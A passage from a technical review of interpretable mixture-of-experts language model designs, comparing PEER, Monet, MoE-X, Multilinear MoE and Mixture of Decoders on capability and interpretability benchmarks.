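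The paper's main proposal, Engram, adds a lookup memory to an MoE model. It scored 3 points higher on MMLU and 5 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard than an ordinary MoE model with the same total size and training compute. How a model uses its parameters can therefore affect reasoning even when total size and training compute stay the same.

Matching only total parameters favors dense models. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026) illustrates this with an MoE model of 21 million parameters. The MoE model's loss was 0.076 lower than that of a dense model with equal active parameters, but 0.018 higher than that of a dense model with equal total parameters, which uses about 40% more weights per token. The 0.018 gap narrowed with longer training. Earlier, Ludziejewski and colleagues matched both total parameters and training compute and found lower losses for MoE models, but that result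 does not show how the models compare on reasoning.

### Fewer active parameters, greater sparsity or smaller experts

Interpretable designs depend on small experts, but most of these studies did not vary expert size on its own.

| Comparison | Active parameters | Share of experts active | Expert size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Ling-mini-beta and dense model | Differ sevenfold | 3.4%, against a fully active dense layer | G = 21, against one large network |
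| Jelassi and colleagues, equal total parameters | Fewer in the MoE model | Lower in the MoE model | G = 4 in all MoE models |
| Abnar and colleagues | Vary | 2–100% | G = 1 or 2, tuned for low loss |
| Nakamura and colleagues, adding experts | Constant | Falls | G = 2 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, activating more experts | Rise | Rises | G = 2 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, splitting experts | Constant | Constant | G = 1 to 8 |

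Nakamura and colleagues come closest to separating the first two causes. When they added experts without changing the active parameters, only sparsity and total size increased, and mathematics performance eventually declined because the amount of training text was fixed. When they activated more experts at the same number of tokens per total parameter, mathematics performance improved. But this also made the models less sparse, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of active parameters.

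Isolating the effect of granularity requires splitting experts while keeping active parameters, total parameters and the activation ratio constant. Tian and colleagues did this but reported only loss. The OLMoE experiments also did this, and smaller experts improved scores on HellaSwag and MMLU. In NVIDIA's test at 56 billion parameters, smaller experts raised the average score by 1.7 points. These results suggest that small experts do not reduce overall ability, at least up to G = 8, but they don't show whether reasoning benefits as much as recall.

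Splitting experts should harm reasoning less than adding them. When experts are split, each token uses proportionally more of them, so each small expert still trains on as many tokens as the original did. Splitting therefore causes neither of the two problems that Nakamura and colleagues identified. A design with thousands of tiny experts that also activates far fewer weights per token could have both problems, and its reasoning scores could then fall for reasons unrelated to expert size.

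## Hundreds of thousands of tiny experts: PEER and Monet

Most of the experts discussed so far have hundreds or thousands of neurons. PEER (2024) and Monet (2025) use far smaller ones. A PEER layer has over a million experts with a single neuron each, and a Monet layer has 262,144 experts with 12 to 24 neurons each. In a model of width 2,048, G is 8,192 for PEER and 512 for Monet. None of the scaling laws is based on runs with G close to these values.

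An ordinary router would need far too much compute for such layers. With a million experts and a model width of 2,048, it would use 2.1 billion weights for every token. PEER and Monet instead use product-key retrieval, which finds the best experts without scoring each one.

### Searching a million keys

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues at Facebook developed the method for memory layers in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). A memory layer is a large table of learned vectors, from which the layer retrieves a few for each token. Each entry in the table has a key, which is also a vector. A small network turns the token's vector into a query, and an entry's score is the inner product of the query and the entry's key (the sum of the products of their matching components). The layer has to find the k entries with the highest scores.

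With 1,048,576 entries, which is 1,024 × 1,024, the search goes as follows.

1. The layer stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys, each half as long as the query. Any half-key from the first list, joined to any half-key from the second, makes one full key. The two lists therefore define all 1,048,576 keys, and the layer never has to write them out.
2. It cuts the query in two and scores the first half against the first list and the second half against the second list.
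3. It keeps the k best half-keys from each list. If k is 16, they form 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.
4. It adds up the two half-scores of each pair, which gives exactly the score of the full key, and keeps the 16 best pairs.

For a smaller example, suppose k is 2. If the best half-scores are 5 and 4 in the first list and 3 and 1 in the second, the four pairs score 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the layer retrieves the two entries that score 8 and 7.

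The search always finds the true top k. If a pair contains a half-key outside the 16 best in its list, replacing that half-key with any of those 16 gives a higher-scoring pair. At least 16 pairs therefore score higher than the original, so it cannot be in the top 16.

Queries in the 2019 design are 512 numbers long. Scoring every full key would take 1,048,576 × 512, or 537 million, multiplications per token. Scoring the half-keys takes 2,048 × 256, or about 0.5 million, which is 1,024 times fewer, and the last step adds 256 additions and a short sort. In a model of width 1,024, producing the query with a single matrix takes another 0.5 million multiplications, so the search no longer accounts for most of the computation. The number of half-keys grows with the square root of the number of entries, so a table four times as large takes only twice as long to search.

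Approximate search could also avoid scoring every key, but it relies on an index. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) points out that such an index is hard to use while the keys are still being trained, because it has to be rebuilt as they change.

Product keys restrict which entries a token can retrieve together. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024) describes the entries as cells of a square grid, with one half-key for each row and one for each column. If a query retrieves a cell, it must also retrieve every cell whose row and column both score higher, so it can't pick 16 unrelated cells. Lample and colleagues used several heads, each with its own query and half-keys, and added up what the heads retrieved. They found that product keys worked better than a table of unrelated keys, so the restriction did no visible harm.

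Their 12-block transformer, with a memory layer in place of one feed-forward layer, reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 15.6. An ordinary 24-block transformer of the same width reached 16.0 and ran at half the speed.

### PEER: experts with one neuron

A memory layer returns the same stored vector whatever the token is. At Google DeepMind, Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, replaced each stored vector with a network of one neuron:

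e(x) = σ(u · x) v

The vector u determines how strongly the neuron responds to the token's vector x, σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and v is the vector the neuron adds to the output. PEER stands for parameter efficient expert retrieval.

In the standard set-up, a layer has 1,048,576 single-neuron experts and eight heads. Each head makes its own query and retrieves 16 experts from the shared pool, so up to 128 neurons process a token. Each head turns its 16 scores into weights with a softmax, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs. In effect, the layer assembles a small feed-forward network for every token. With larger experts, neurons can be selected only in fixed groups, whereas the networks PEER assembles for different tokens can share any number of neurons, which He expected to help the model reuse what it learns.

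Xu Owen He designed PEER for efficiency, not interpretability. He extrapolated from Krajewski and colleagues' finding that finer experts lower the loss. He also hoped that a model could learn continually by freezing its old experts and adding new ones.

To test the design, he took dense transformers of different sizes and replaced the feed-forward layer in the middle block only. He trained all the models on C4. For each of two compute budgets, he varied model size and training length together and picked the best model of each kind. The table gives their perplexities on C4 and two other texts (lower is better).

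| Training compute | Text | Dense | MoE, 128 full-sized experts | Memory layer | PEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | C4 | 23.84 | 21.41 | 21.92 | 20.63 |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | The Pile | 24.55 | 23.26 | 20.49 | 19.01 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | C4 | 18.31 | 17.12 | 17.36 | 16.45 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | The Pile | 18.19 | 17.41 | 16.34 | 14.99 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | LAMBADA (passages from novels) | 12.28 | 12.97 | 11.18 | 10.33 |

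PEER had the lowest perplexity on all five datasets in He's paper, at both compute budgets. On C4 at the larger budget, its loss was 0.107 below the dense model's and 0.040 below the MoE model's. Judging by how much the larger budget lowered each model's loss, the dense model would need about 60% more compute to match PEER's loss, and the MoE model about 25% more. On the Pile, PEER's lead over the MoE model was much larger, at 0.15.

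The comparison with the memory layer is the cleanest. Both layers search the same number of entries in the same way, and both use the same number of stored weights per token, because the memory layer retrieves 32 vectors per head and PEER retrieves 16 experts with two vectors each. PEER's lower loss suggests that retrieving neurons works better than retrieving fixed vectors. But PEER also stores twice as many weights in total, which may account for part of the gain.

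The comparison with the MoE model shows less about expert size. The MoE model's experts were full-sized, and He did not test a moderately fine-grained design like DeepSeekMoE. Each expert also picked its own tokens, which did worse in OLMoE's tests than having each token pick its experts. The models may also differ in total parameters. He chose 128 experts for the MoE model so that both kinds of model would cover the same range of sizes, but with feed-forward layers of the usual width, the MoE and PEER layers have the same number of weights only in a model of width 2,048. At width 1,024, the PEER layer has twice as many.

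In a further experiment, He varied the number of experts and kept 128 active:

| Experts in the layer | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 23.47 |
| 65,536 | 22.55 |
| 262,144 | 21.47 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.64 |

Each fourfold increase lowered the loss by 0.04 to 0.05, with no sign of levelling off. In another experiment, he kept a million experts and raised the number of active ones from 32 to 512. The loss generally fell, though by less and less, and activating more experts took more memory. Every expert still had one neuron, so the gains in both experiments came from adding total or active parameters. The experiments don't show that a million one-neuron experts are better than, say, 16,384 experts with 64 neurons each.

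PEER retrieved every one of its million experts at least once on the validation text. It used them unevenly, about as unevenly as if it had split its routing weight equally among a third of them. Normalizing the queries across each batch of tokens made the usage more even and lowered the perplexity slightly, from 20.73 to 20.64.

### Later uses of product keys

He compared models by operation count, which understates the running time of one-neuron experts, and noted that a fast implementation might need specialized kernels.

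Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, report that their design takes much less wall-clock time than PEER at the same number of active FLOPs. Its router compresses the token's vector to, for example, 16 numbers and uses them to score every expert. The work still grows in proportion to the number of experts, not its square root, but each expert adds very little. In a model of width 2,048, the layer can have about 128 times as many experts as one with a standard router for the same compute. Models with the extra experts did better on questions that need factual knowledge and about equally well on reasoning, which fits earlier evidence that total parameters mainly improve recall.

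*Memory Layers at Scale* and *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* continue the 2019 line of work, using product keys to retrieve stored vectors. Monet is the main successor to PEER for interpretability, and *Interpretable by Construction* describes a smaller project that builds on both PEER and Monet.

### Monet: experts made from shared parts

In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) wanted to put tiny experts in every block of the model, because PEER changes only one block and leaves the knowledge in the others as hard to reach as before. Doing this with PEER would take too much memory. By their calculation, putting a million PEER experts in every block of a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters.

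Monet applies the product structure to the experts as well as to the keys. A layer stores 512 parts of one kind and 512 of another, and each expert combines one part of each kind, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The researchers tried two ways to split an expert into parts.

In horizontal decomposition, a bottom part turns the token's vector into hidden values and a top part turns these into an output. The expert made from bottom part i and top part j computes

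E(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

where U and V are matrices and b and c are small added vectors.

In vertical decomposition, each part spans the expert from input to output. If an expert has 16 hidden neurons, the left part computes eight of them and the first half of the output vector, and the right part computes the other eight and the second half. Each half of the output depends on all 16 neurons.

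Both versions need the same number of weights. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 2,048, the 512 bottom parts hold 512 × 16 × 2,048, or 16.8 million, weights. The top parts hold the same number, for a total of 33.6 million. If the 262,144 experts were separate networks, they would need 17.2 billion. The number of weights grows with the square root of the number of experts, so four times as many experts need twice as many weights.

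An ordinary feed-forward layer of this width also has 33.6 million weights, because 512 × 16 is 8,192, four times the model width. The two counts match at all three model sizes, so Monet's expansion rate is 1, whereas the expert layers of the MoE models in the scaling-law studies store many times as many weights as a dense layer.

Monet doesn't save computation either. In the horizontal version, the layer processes a token like this:

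1. It computes the hidden values of all 512 bottom parts.
2. Each head multiplies every part's values by a routing weight, which is zero for parts that the router did not choose, and adds them up into a single list of 16 numbers.
3. The top parts, weighted in the same way, turn these lists into the output.

This gives the same result as running each chosen expert separately, because an expert's routing weight is the product of the routing weights of its bottom and top parts. Selecting only the chosen parts for each token would be awkward on the hardware, so the layer computes them all. Every expert parameter is therefore used for every token, and Monet uses as much compute as a dense model, plus the compute for routing.

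Judging by the published parameter counts, a separate router in every layer would add about half as many weights as the experts have, so Park and colleagues reuse each routing decision for four consecutive layers. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, separate routers raised the total to 1.77 billion parameters and the computation by 19%, but improved the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points. The router avoids sorting by using batch statistics to estimate the score needed for selection. Two training penalties promote even use of all the parts and confident routing of each token.

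### Monet's scores beside a dense model

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. For comparison, they trained dense models with Meta's LLaMA architecture on the same data.

| Monet | Dense model | Layers | Width | Neurons per expert | Routing heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 770 million | 24 | 1,536 | 12 | 6 |
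| 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 8 |
| 4.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 32 | 3,072 | 24 | 12 |

The layers, widths and other settings are Monet's. The next table gives the average score on eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with zero and five worked examples in the prompt. The number in parentheses is the gap to the dense model in percentage points.

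| Monet size | Examples in prompt | Dense | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 0 | 46.3 | 45.3 (−1.0) | 44.6 (−1.7) |
| 1.4 billion | 0 | 48.4 | 47.8 (−0.6) | 46.3 (−2.1) |
| 4.1 billion | 0 | 52.0 | 51.1 (−0.9) | 50.3 (−1.7) |
| 850 million | 5 | 49.2 | 48.5 (−0.7) | 46.6 (−2.6) |
| 1.4 billion | 5 | 51.8 | 51.0 (−0.8) | 48.7 (−3.1) |
| 4.1 billion | 5 | 56.7 | 55.0 (−1.7) | 53.5 (−3.2) |

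Park and colleagues describe Monet as competitive with dense models. The vertical version is close, but it scored lower than the dense models in all six comparisons. It also scored lower every time on MMLU and on HellaSwag, so a few unlucky tests don't explain the difference. With five examples in the prompt, the gap was widest for the largest model, but without examples it did not grow with size. One training run per size is too few to reveal a trend.

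To put a gap of a point or two in perspective, going from 770 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised the dense model's average without examples by 2.1 points. The horizontal Monet with 1.4 billion parameters therefore only matched a dense model about half its size. Interpolating between the dense models' scores, the vertical Monet with 1.4 billion parameters matched a dense model with about 1.1 billion, and the one with 4.1 billion matched a dense model with about 2.6 to 2.9 billion. Since all the models trained on the same number of tokens, vertical Monet used roughly 25% more training compute than an equally good dense model at 1.4 billion parameters and 40% to 55% more at 4.1 billion. These estimates are rough, because a change of half a point in one average would shift them considerably.

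The middle-sized Monet had 9% more parameters than its dense counterpart and used 8% more computation per token, so a strict match would widen the gap between them a little. Park and colleagues give operation counts but no running times. They trained all the models with the same settings, without tuning those settings separately for each architecture. However, they chose the strength of Monet's two penalties by comparing four options on the evaluation benchmarks. The average scores ranged from 50.2 to 51.0, a spread as wide as the gap to the dense model at that size, so this choice may have helped Monet slightly.

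The main weakness is that the researchers trained no ordinary MoE model under the same conditions. They only ran the same tests on the released OLMoE, which averaged 50.2 without examples after its first 100 billion training tokens. How Monet compares depends on what one matches:

- **Total parameters.** OLMoE has 6.9 billion, and the vertical Monet with 4.1 billion scored 0.9 points higher.
- **Active parameters.** OLMoE has 1.3 billion, and it scored 2.4 points higher than the vertical Monet with 1.4 billion.

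The data and training schedules differed, so neither gap is a clean measurement. Still, the second gap suggests that Monet looks better against the dense baseline than it would against the best alternative at equal compute. At the middle size, vertical Monet's efficiency leverage over a dense model is about 0.8. In OLMoE's experiments, an ordinary MoE model had a leverage of about 3 at a similar budget. Together, these figures imply that Monet needs nearly four times the MoE model's compute for the same quality, although one figure comes from benchmark scores and the other from loss. The MoE model would need nearly five times Monet's storage.

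All eight tests are multiple-choice, and none covers multi-step mathematics, where very sparse MoE models tend to do worse. Monet uses all its weights for every token and might avoid that problem, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

"Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers" also argues that using Monet is better than interpreting a dense model with a sparse autoencoder. Google's Gemma 2 2B fell from 57.1 to 47.3 on the same tests when an autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the outputs of its feed-forward layers. Someone who only wants to observe the model can avoid this loss by leaving its original activations in place.

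### How monosemantic Monet's experts are

Park and colleagues support their claim of monosemantic experts by listing the tokens that activate particular experts most. One expert responds to the names of US states, another to cartilage. "Bay" activates one expert in phrases like "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian", so these experts seem to depend on meaning, not just spelling.

The researchers selected these examples from 262,144 experts in each of six groups of layers, and some of them fit their labels poorly. Seven of the top ten tokens for the expert labelled "Bay Areas" are the word "Water" in the names of water authorities. An expert labelled "Biology" in the appendix responds to "tortoise", but also to "tortilla", "tortured" and "Torture-Test", so it seems to detect a string of letters. The paper has no count of how many experts respond to only one concept. In another test,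 the model described its own experts, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that they judged these descriptions only informally.

The Monet paper also tested the effect of removing experts. It assigned an expert to one of 14 MMLU subjects if the expert's average routing weight was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other. It then blocked all the experts for one subject at a time. For comparison, it blocked the most active experts in OLMoE and selected neurons in the dense model. The table shows the results averaged over the 14 subjects.

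| Model | Change in the target subject (points) | Average change in the other subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense, 1.3 billion | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Removal was far more selective in Monet. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers had to use a different method in each model to choose what to remove. For example, none of OLMoE's experts met the criterion used for Monet, and the researchers removed about 6% of the dense model's neurons per subject but only 2.2% of Monet's experts.

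Monet's low scores also limit what the test can show. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25%. Blocking the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score from 29.6 to 24.1, which left no measurable ability, but Monet had started only 4.6 points above guessing. In biology, the score fell from 40.5 to 35.8, so Monet kept about 70% of its margin over guessing.

A version of Monet trained on program code gave stronger evidence. Park and colleagues measured the share of programming problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. Blocking the Python experts lowered this share from 31.6% to 1.1% for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for five other languages. Blocking the experts for any one of those five lowered that language's score by 9 to 27 points, again with little damage to the others. JavaScript had the most experts assigned to it, about 175,000, and its score fell the least.

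They also removed experts whose activity correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of the experts left the average benchmark score unchanged and reduced the share of deliberately provocative prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 93% to 77%. Removing 14.4% reduced that share to 56% but also lowered the benchmark average by 1.1 points.

These tests remove very large groups, with biology alone accounting for about 40,000 of the 1.57 million combinations of expert and layer group. The results show that the routing separates subjects and programming languages, which is useful for control. However, a group could be specialized in biology even if each of its members responded to several biological concepts. About two-thirds of the experts did not favor any subject strongly enough for the researchers to assign them to one.

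Shared weights make individual experts harder to interpret than their number suggests. Each part belongs to 512 experts, so deleting one expert's weights would damage 1,022 others. The only way to disable one expert alone is to block its combination in the router. Two experts with the same bottom part also compute identical hidden values. Four consecutive layers share their routing, so each expert number in the examples refers to four different networks.

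The experts can't respond independently of one another either. The 262,144 experts are combinations of 1,024 trained parts, 512 of each of two kinds. Within one head, an expert's routing weight is the product of the weights for its two parts. Suppose a token needs the expert made from parts 3 and 40 and the one made from parts 7 and 90. If the same head chooses all four parts, it also activates the experts made from parts 3 and 90 and from parts 7 and 40, even if they are irrelevant to the token. Other heads can choose differently, which may reduce the problem.

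## Other expert layers designed for interpretability

In Monet, each whole expert is supposed to represent a single concept, whereas MoE-X relies on individual neurons inside a few large experts. Multilinear MoE has hundreds of experts that share their weights, and Mixture of Decoders replaces a layer in an already trained model. The last three all come with claims of little or no loss of capability, which depend on what the researchers held equal in their comparisons.

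### MoE-X: large experts with sparse neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, first trained small transformers on written records of chess games. Chess is convenient because the position on the board is known at every move, so one can check what a neuron responds to. With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 facts to look for, such as a white knight standing on f3. The researchers used two scores:

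- **Coverage.** For each fact, they found the single neuron that detects it best and computed its F1 score, which is 1 if the neuron finds every case without false alarms. Coverage is the average over all the facts.
- **Reconstruction.** They kept only the neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a fact, predicted the whole board from these, and computed the F1 score of the prediction.

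In dense models, coverage rose when the feed-forward layers had more neurons. It usually also rose when fewer neurons were active at once, although the sparsest setting was not always best.

An MoE layer can be rewritten as one wide, sparse layer of this kind. Let z₁ be the list of neuron values in the first expert, V₁ its output matrix and ω₁ its router weight. The output of the layer is

ω₁V₁z₁ + ω₂V₂z₂ + … = Vz

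where V is all the output matrices side by side and z is all the lists joined end to end, each multiplied by its router weight. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons, z has 16,384 entries, and if two experts are active, at least 12,288 of the entries are zero.

The remaining 4,096 entries are a problem for interpretability, because nearly all of them are nonzero with the usual GELU nonlinearity. MoE-X therefore uses ReLU, which sets negative values to exactly zero, and a router that prefers the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. The router estimates this without running the experts:

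1. It takes the mean and variance of each expert's input weights, separately for every dimension of the token's vector.
2. From these and the token's vector, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the neurons would have before the ReLU, on the assumption that the weights follow a normal distribution.
3. The expected share of active neurons is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
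4. It chooses the k experts with the lowest share and applies a softmax to their values of −erf(μ/(σ√2)), which is a rescaled version of the same quantity.

If μ/σ is −1 for one expert and −1.5 for another, the expected shares are 16% and 7%, or about 325 and 137 of 2,048 neurons. The two experts get weights of 0.45 and 0.55. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through this estimate, which pushes the chosen experts towards even fewer active neurons. About 313 neurons were active per token with ReLU and an ordinary router, and about 166 with the new router.

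Each expert in MoE-X is as large as an ordinary feed-forward layer, so G is 1. MoE-X therefore tests whether sparse neurons reduce capability, not whether small experts do.

### The chess results

Yang and colleagues matched the active parameters of all their chess models. The table leaves out two dense models with other nonlinearities.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
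| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary MoE, 2 of 8 experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 2 of 8 experts | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X had the best interpretability scores and a slightly lower loss than the dense model. But the losses of all nine models are within 0.007 of one another, so this task is a poor test for a capability cost.

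The comparison with the dense model is also unequal in two ways. MoE-X stores four times as many expert weights as it uses, and it started from the weights of a trained dense model, so it had more training in total. Yang and colleagues checked how much the head start helped:

| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| MoE-X from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |
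| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from dense weights | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The fair comparisons are between the first two rows and between the last two. MoE-X leads in both, but its reconstruction lead is only 0.05 when it starts from random weights, compared with 0.17 when it starts from a dense model. The dense loss of 0.213 appears to come from the shorter run, so a dense model with the same total training might have closed the gap of 0.002. In a dense chess model, coverage also kept rising after the loss stopped improving, so two models with equal loss may differ in interpretability only because one trained longer.

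Ordinary MoE already provides most of the gain in coverage, which is consistent with Herbst and colleagues' evidence that neurons in ordinary MoE models are less polysemantic than those in dense models. Most of the further gain in reconstruction comes from switching the experts from GELU to ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only 0.011. Strangely, ReLU lowered both the coverage and reconstruction scores in the dense model.

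An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that routing may be unnecessary. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.428 for MoE-X, which has 16,384 neurons per layer and uses a quarter of them at a time. The training settings may have differed, so the scores may not be comparable. If they are, a wide dense layer would give better coverage than MoE-X for anyone willing to use twice the feed-forward computation.

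PEER and both versions of Monet did worse than the plain dense model on both scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys are the cause, because they prevent the model from choosing experts independently. The scores measure individual neurons, so they are a fair test of PEER, whose experts are single neurons, but a less fair test of Monet, whose experts have more than one.

### MoE-X on ordinary text

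Language models are a more sensitive test of capability. The researchers trained ordinary MoE models, MoE-X and dense models with GPT-2's architecture on about 33 billion tokens, a little over three passes through 10 billion tokens of web text. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
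| Dense, small | 124 million | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 | 44.36 |
| Ordinary MoE, small | 180 million | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 | 38.90 |
| MoE-X, small | 180 million | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 | 42.58 |
| Dense, medium | 354 million | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 | 35.70 |
| Ordinary MoE, medium | 555 million | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555 million | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 | 35.16 |

MoE-X beat GPT-2 on every text, but it used 45% to 57% more active parameters. Interpolating between the two dense models roughly corrects for this. By that estimate, the small MoE-X matches a dense model with about 200 to 225 million parameters on three of the texts and one with about 150 million on WikiText-2. It uses 180 million active parameters, so it is about as good as a dense model with the same number, or slightly better, though it stores about 520 million parameters.

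The ordinary MoE model is the better baseline, because it has the same number of active and total parameters as MoE-X. Averaged over the four texts, the loss of MoE-X was 0.03 higher at the small size and about 0.004 lower at the medium size. The sign of the difference also varies from text to text. On OpenWebText, the loss of MoE-X was 0.056 higher at the small size and 0.043 lower at the medium size. Without repeated runs, one can't tell whether MoE-X really performs worse, but if it does, the difference is probably small.

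To measure interpretability, Yang and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B read passages that activate a neuron and write a short description of what the passages have in common. Llama then used the description to guess which other passages would activate the neuron. They did this for 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in each model they tested. The descriptions of MoE-X neurons include times of day and ordinal numbers. On this test, the small MoE-X did about as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on the small GPT-2. The medium MoE-X did better, but partly because it is a larger model.

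They also report that GPT-2's perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 22.83 to 31.60 when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. As with Monet's similar comparison, the model performs worse only if it is run on the reconstructed activations.

### Multilinear MoE: many experts built from shared components

In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, each expert is a complete linear layer, and a router weights the outputs of all the experts before they are summed. The router can set many of these weights to exactly zero, and the number of active experts is not fixed. The models needed no balancing penalty.

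Storing such experts separately would take far too much memory. In a model the size of GPT-2, one feed-forward matrix turns 768 numbers into 3,072, so 256 versions of it would hold 604 million weights. The design avoids this by building every expert from the same R components. Component r has an input vector u_r, an output vector v_r and one number s for each expert, which sets how much of the component that expert uses. The matrix of expert n is

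s_n1 × u₁v₁ᵀ + s_n2 × u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_nR × u_Rv_Rᵀ

The layer has R × (256 + 768 + 3,072) weights in total. With R = 576, that is 2.36 million, exactly as many as in a single ordinary matrix. The layer never has to write out the experts' matrices. It multiplies the token's vector by the input vectors, mixes the experts' numbers according to the router weights, multiplies the two results component by component, and adds up the output vectors accordingly. (A second version uses a different factorization, which can be more economical for very large numbers of experts.)

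Each expert has its own row of numbers, so setting that row to zero deletes the expert without damaging any other, unlike in Monet.

To measure polysemanticity, the researchers fine-tuned two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINO, with a multilinear layer at or near the end. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then deleted one expert at a time and recorded the fraction of accuracy lost in each class. An expert's polysemanticity is the distance between this list of losses and a list with a 1 for the most affected class and 0 for all the others. An expert scores 0 if deleting it eliminates all accuracy on one class without affecting the others, and 0.87 if deleting it halves the accuracy on only three classes.

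The average of this score fell as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. The pictures somewhat support this trend. One expert in a layer of 32 handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, while many experts in a layer of 256 handled a single class or a group of similar classes.

One weakness of the score is that it depends on how hard an expert is to replace as well as how specialized it is. An expert whose removal affects only one class, and lowers that class's accuracy by just a tenth, scores 0.9, worse than the expert that affects three. The average also leaves out experts whose removal changes nothing. With 1,024 experts for 1,000 classes, one expert per class is a natural solution. Text has no such list of classes, and the experiment doesn't show how many experts a language model would need.

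A second experiment tested whether specialized experts are useful for editing a model. A classifier of celebrity photographs identified the age of older women correctly only 55.5% of the time. The researchers found which of its 128 experts handled these photographs and, without retraining, changed the output whenever that combination was active. Accuracy for the group rose to 86.6%, but accuracy over the whole test set fell from 89.0% to 84.7%. For blond men, a similar edit raised accuracy on hair color from 40.9% to 84.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only one point.

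For the capability test, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* compared complete models with the same number of parameters:

| Model | Measure | Ordinary layers | Multilinear layers, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer, 18.5 million parameters | ImageNet accuracy | 70.3% | 71.3%, 71.3% |
| CLIP, final layer only | ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 78.1%, 78.7% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Loss on OpenWebText | 2.876 | 2.893, 2.886 |

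The image models improved slightly, and the language models were slightly worse, with losses 0.010 and 0.017 higher. Yang and colleagues' larger dense model has 2.9 times as many parameters as their smaller one, and its loss on the same text is 0.28 lower. At that rate, the language models' higher loss is equivalent to having about 4% to 6% fewer parameters.

This comparison comes closest in this section to matching both parameters and computation. Parameters and operations both match, but the count leaves out the router, which, judging by its dimensions, adds about 4% to the computation of each language-model block. However, as with Monet, the baseline is a dense model and the expansion rate is only 1. The interpretability result also comes from a different setting. For GPT-2, the researchers show only examples, such as an expert for compound adjectives and one for comparison operators,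 and concede that the experts are not always monosemantic.

### Mixture of Decoders: replacing a trained layer

Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to existing models. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im et al., 2025) replaces one feed-forward layer with an imitation that is easier to interpret. The usual imitation is a transcoder, a much wider feed-forward layer that keeps only its K most active neurons for each token. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the output, so with K = 32 the output is a sum of 32 vectors from a learned list. This sum is easy to interpret, but the transcoder is often a poor copy of the original layer, which can use all of its neurons at once.

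Mixture of Decoders keeps the dense hidden vector z and makes the second half of the layer sparse instead. Each expert is a full matrix from z to the output, and the router picks K experts. To save memory, the experts are all versions of one shared matrix D, and expert n has only its own vector c_n, with one number for each output dimension. The layer computes

output = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) ∗ (Dᵀz)

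where a₁, a₂ and so on are the router weights, zero for experts that the router did not pick, and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. In effect, the chosen experts jointly set a volume control for each output of an otherwise ordinary layer. As long as no entry of c_n is zero, an expert's matrix has the same rank as D, so even a single expert can produce as wide a range of outputs as the shared matrix allows.

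For Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the layer has 86,015 experts. Storing them as separate matrices would require 2.16 trillion weights, whereas the whole layer needs 604 million in this form.

Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 replacement layers in four models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 480 million tokens. When they put the replacements into the original models, Mixture of Decoders gave a lower next-token loss than transcoders with the same number of parameters, at every value of K, the number of active units. The advantage was greatest when K was small. At the smallest K, the error in reproducing the original layer's output was up to ten times smaller. Low-rank multilinear layers also beat the transcoders but lost accuracy as the rank fell, which suggests that the full-rank matrices are important.

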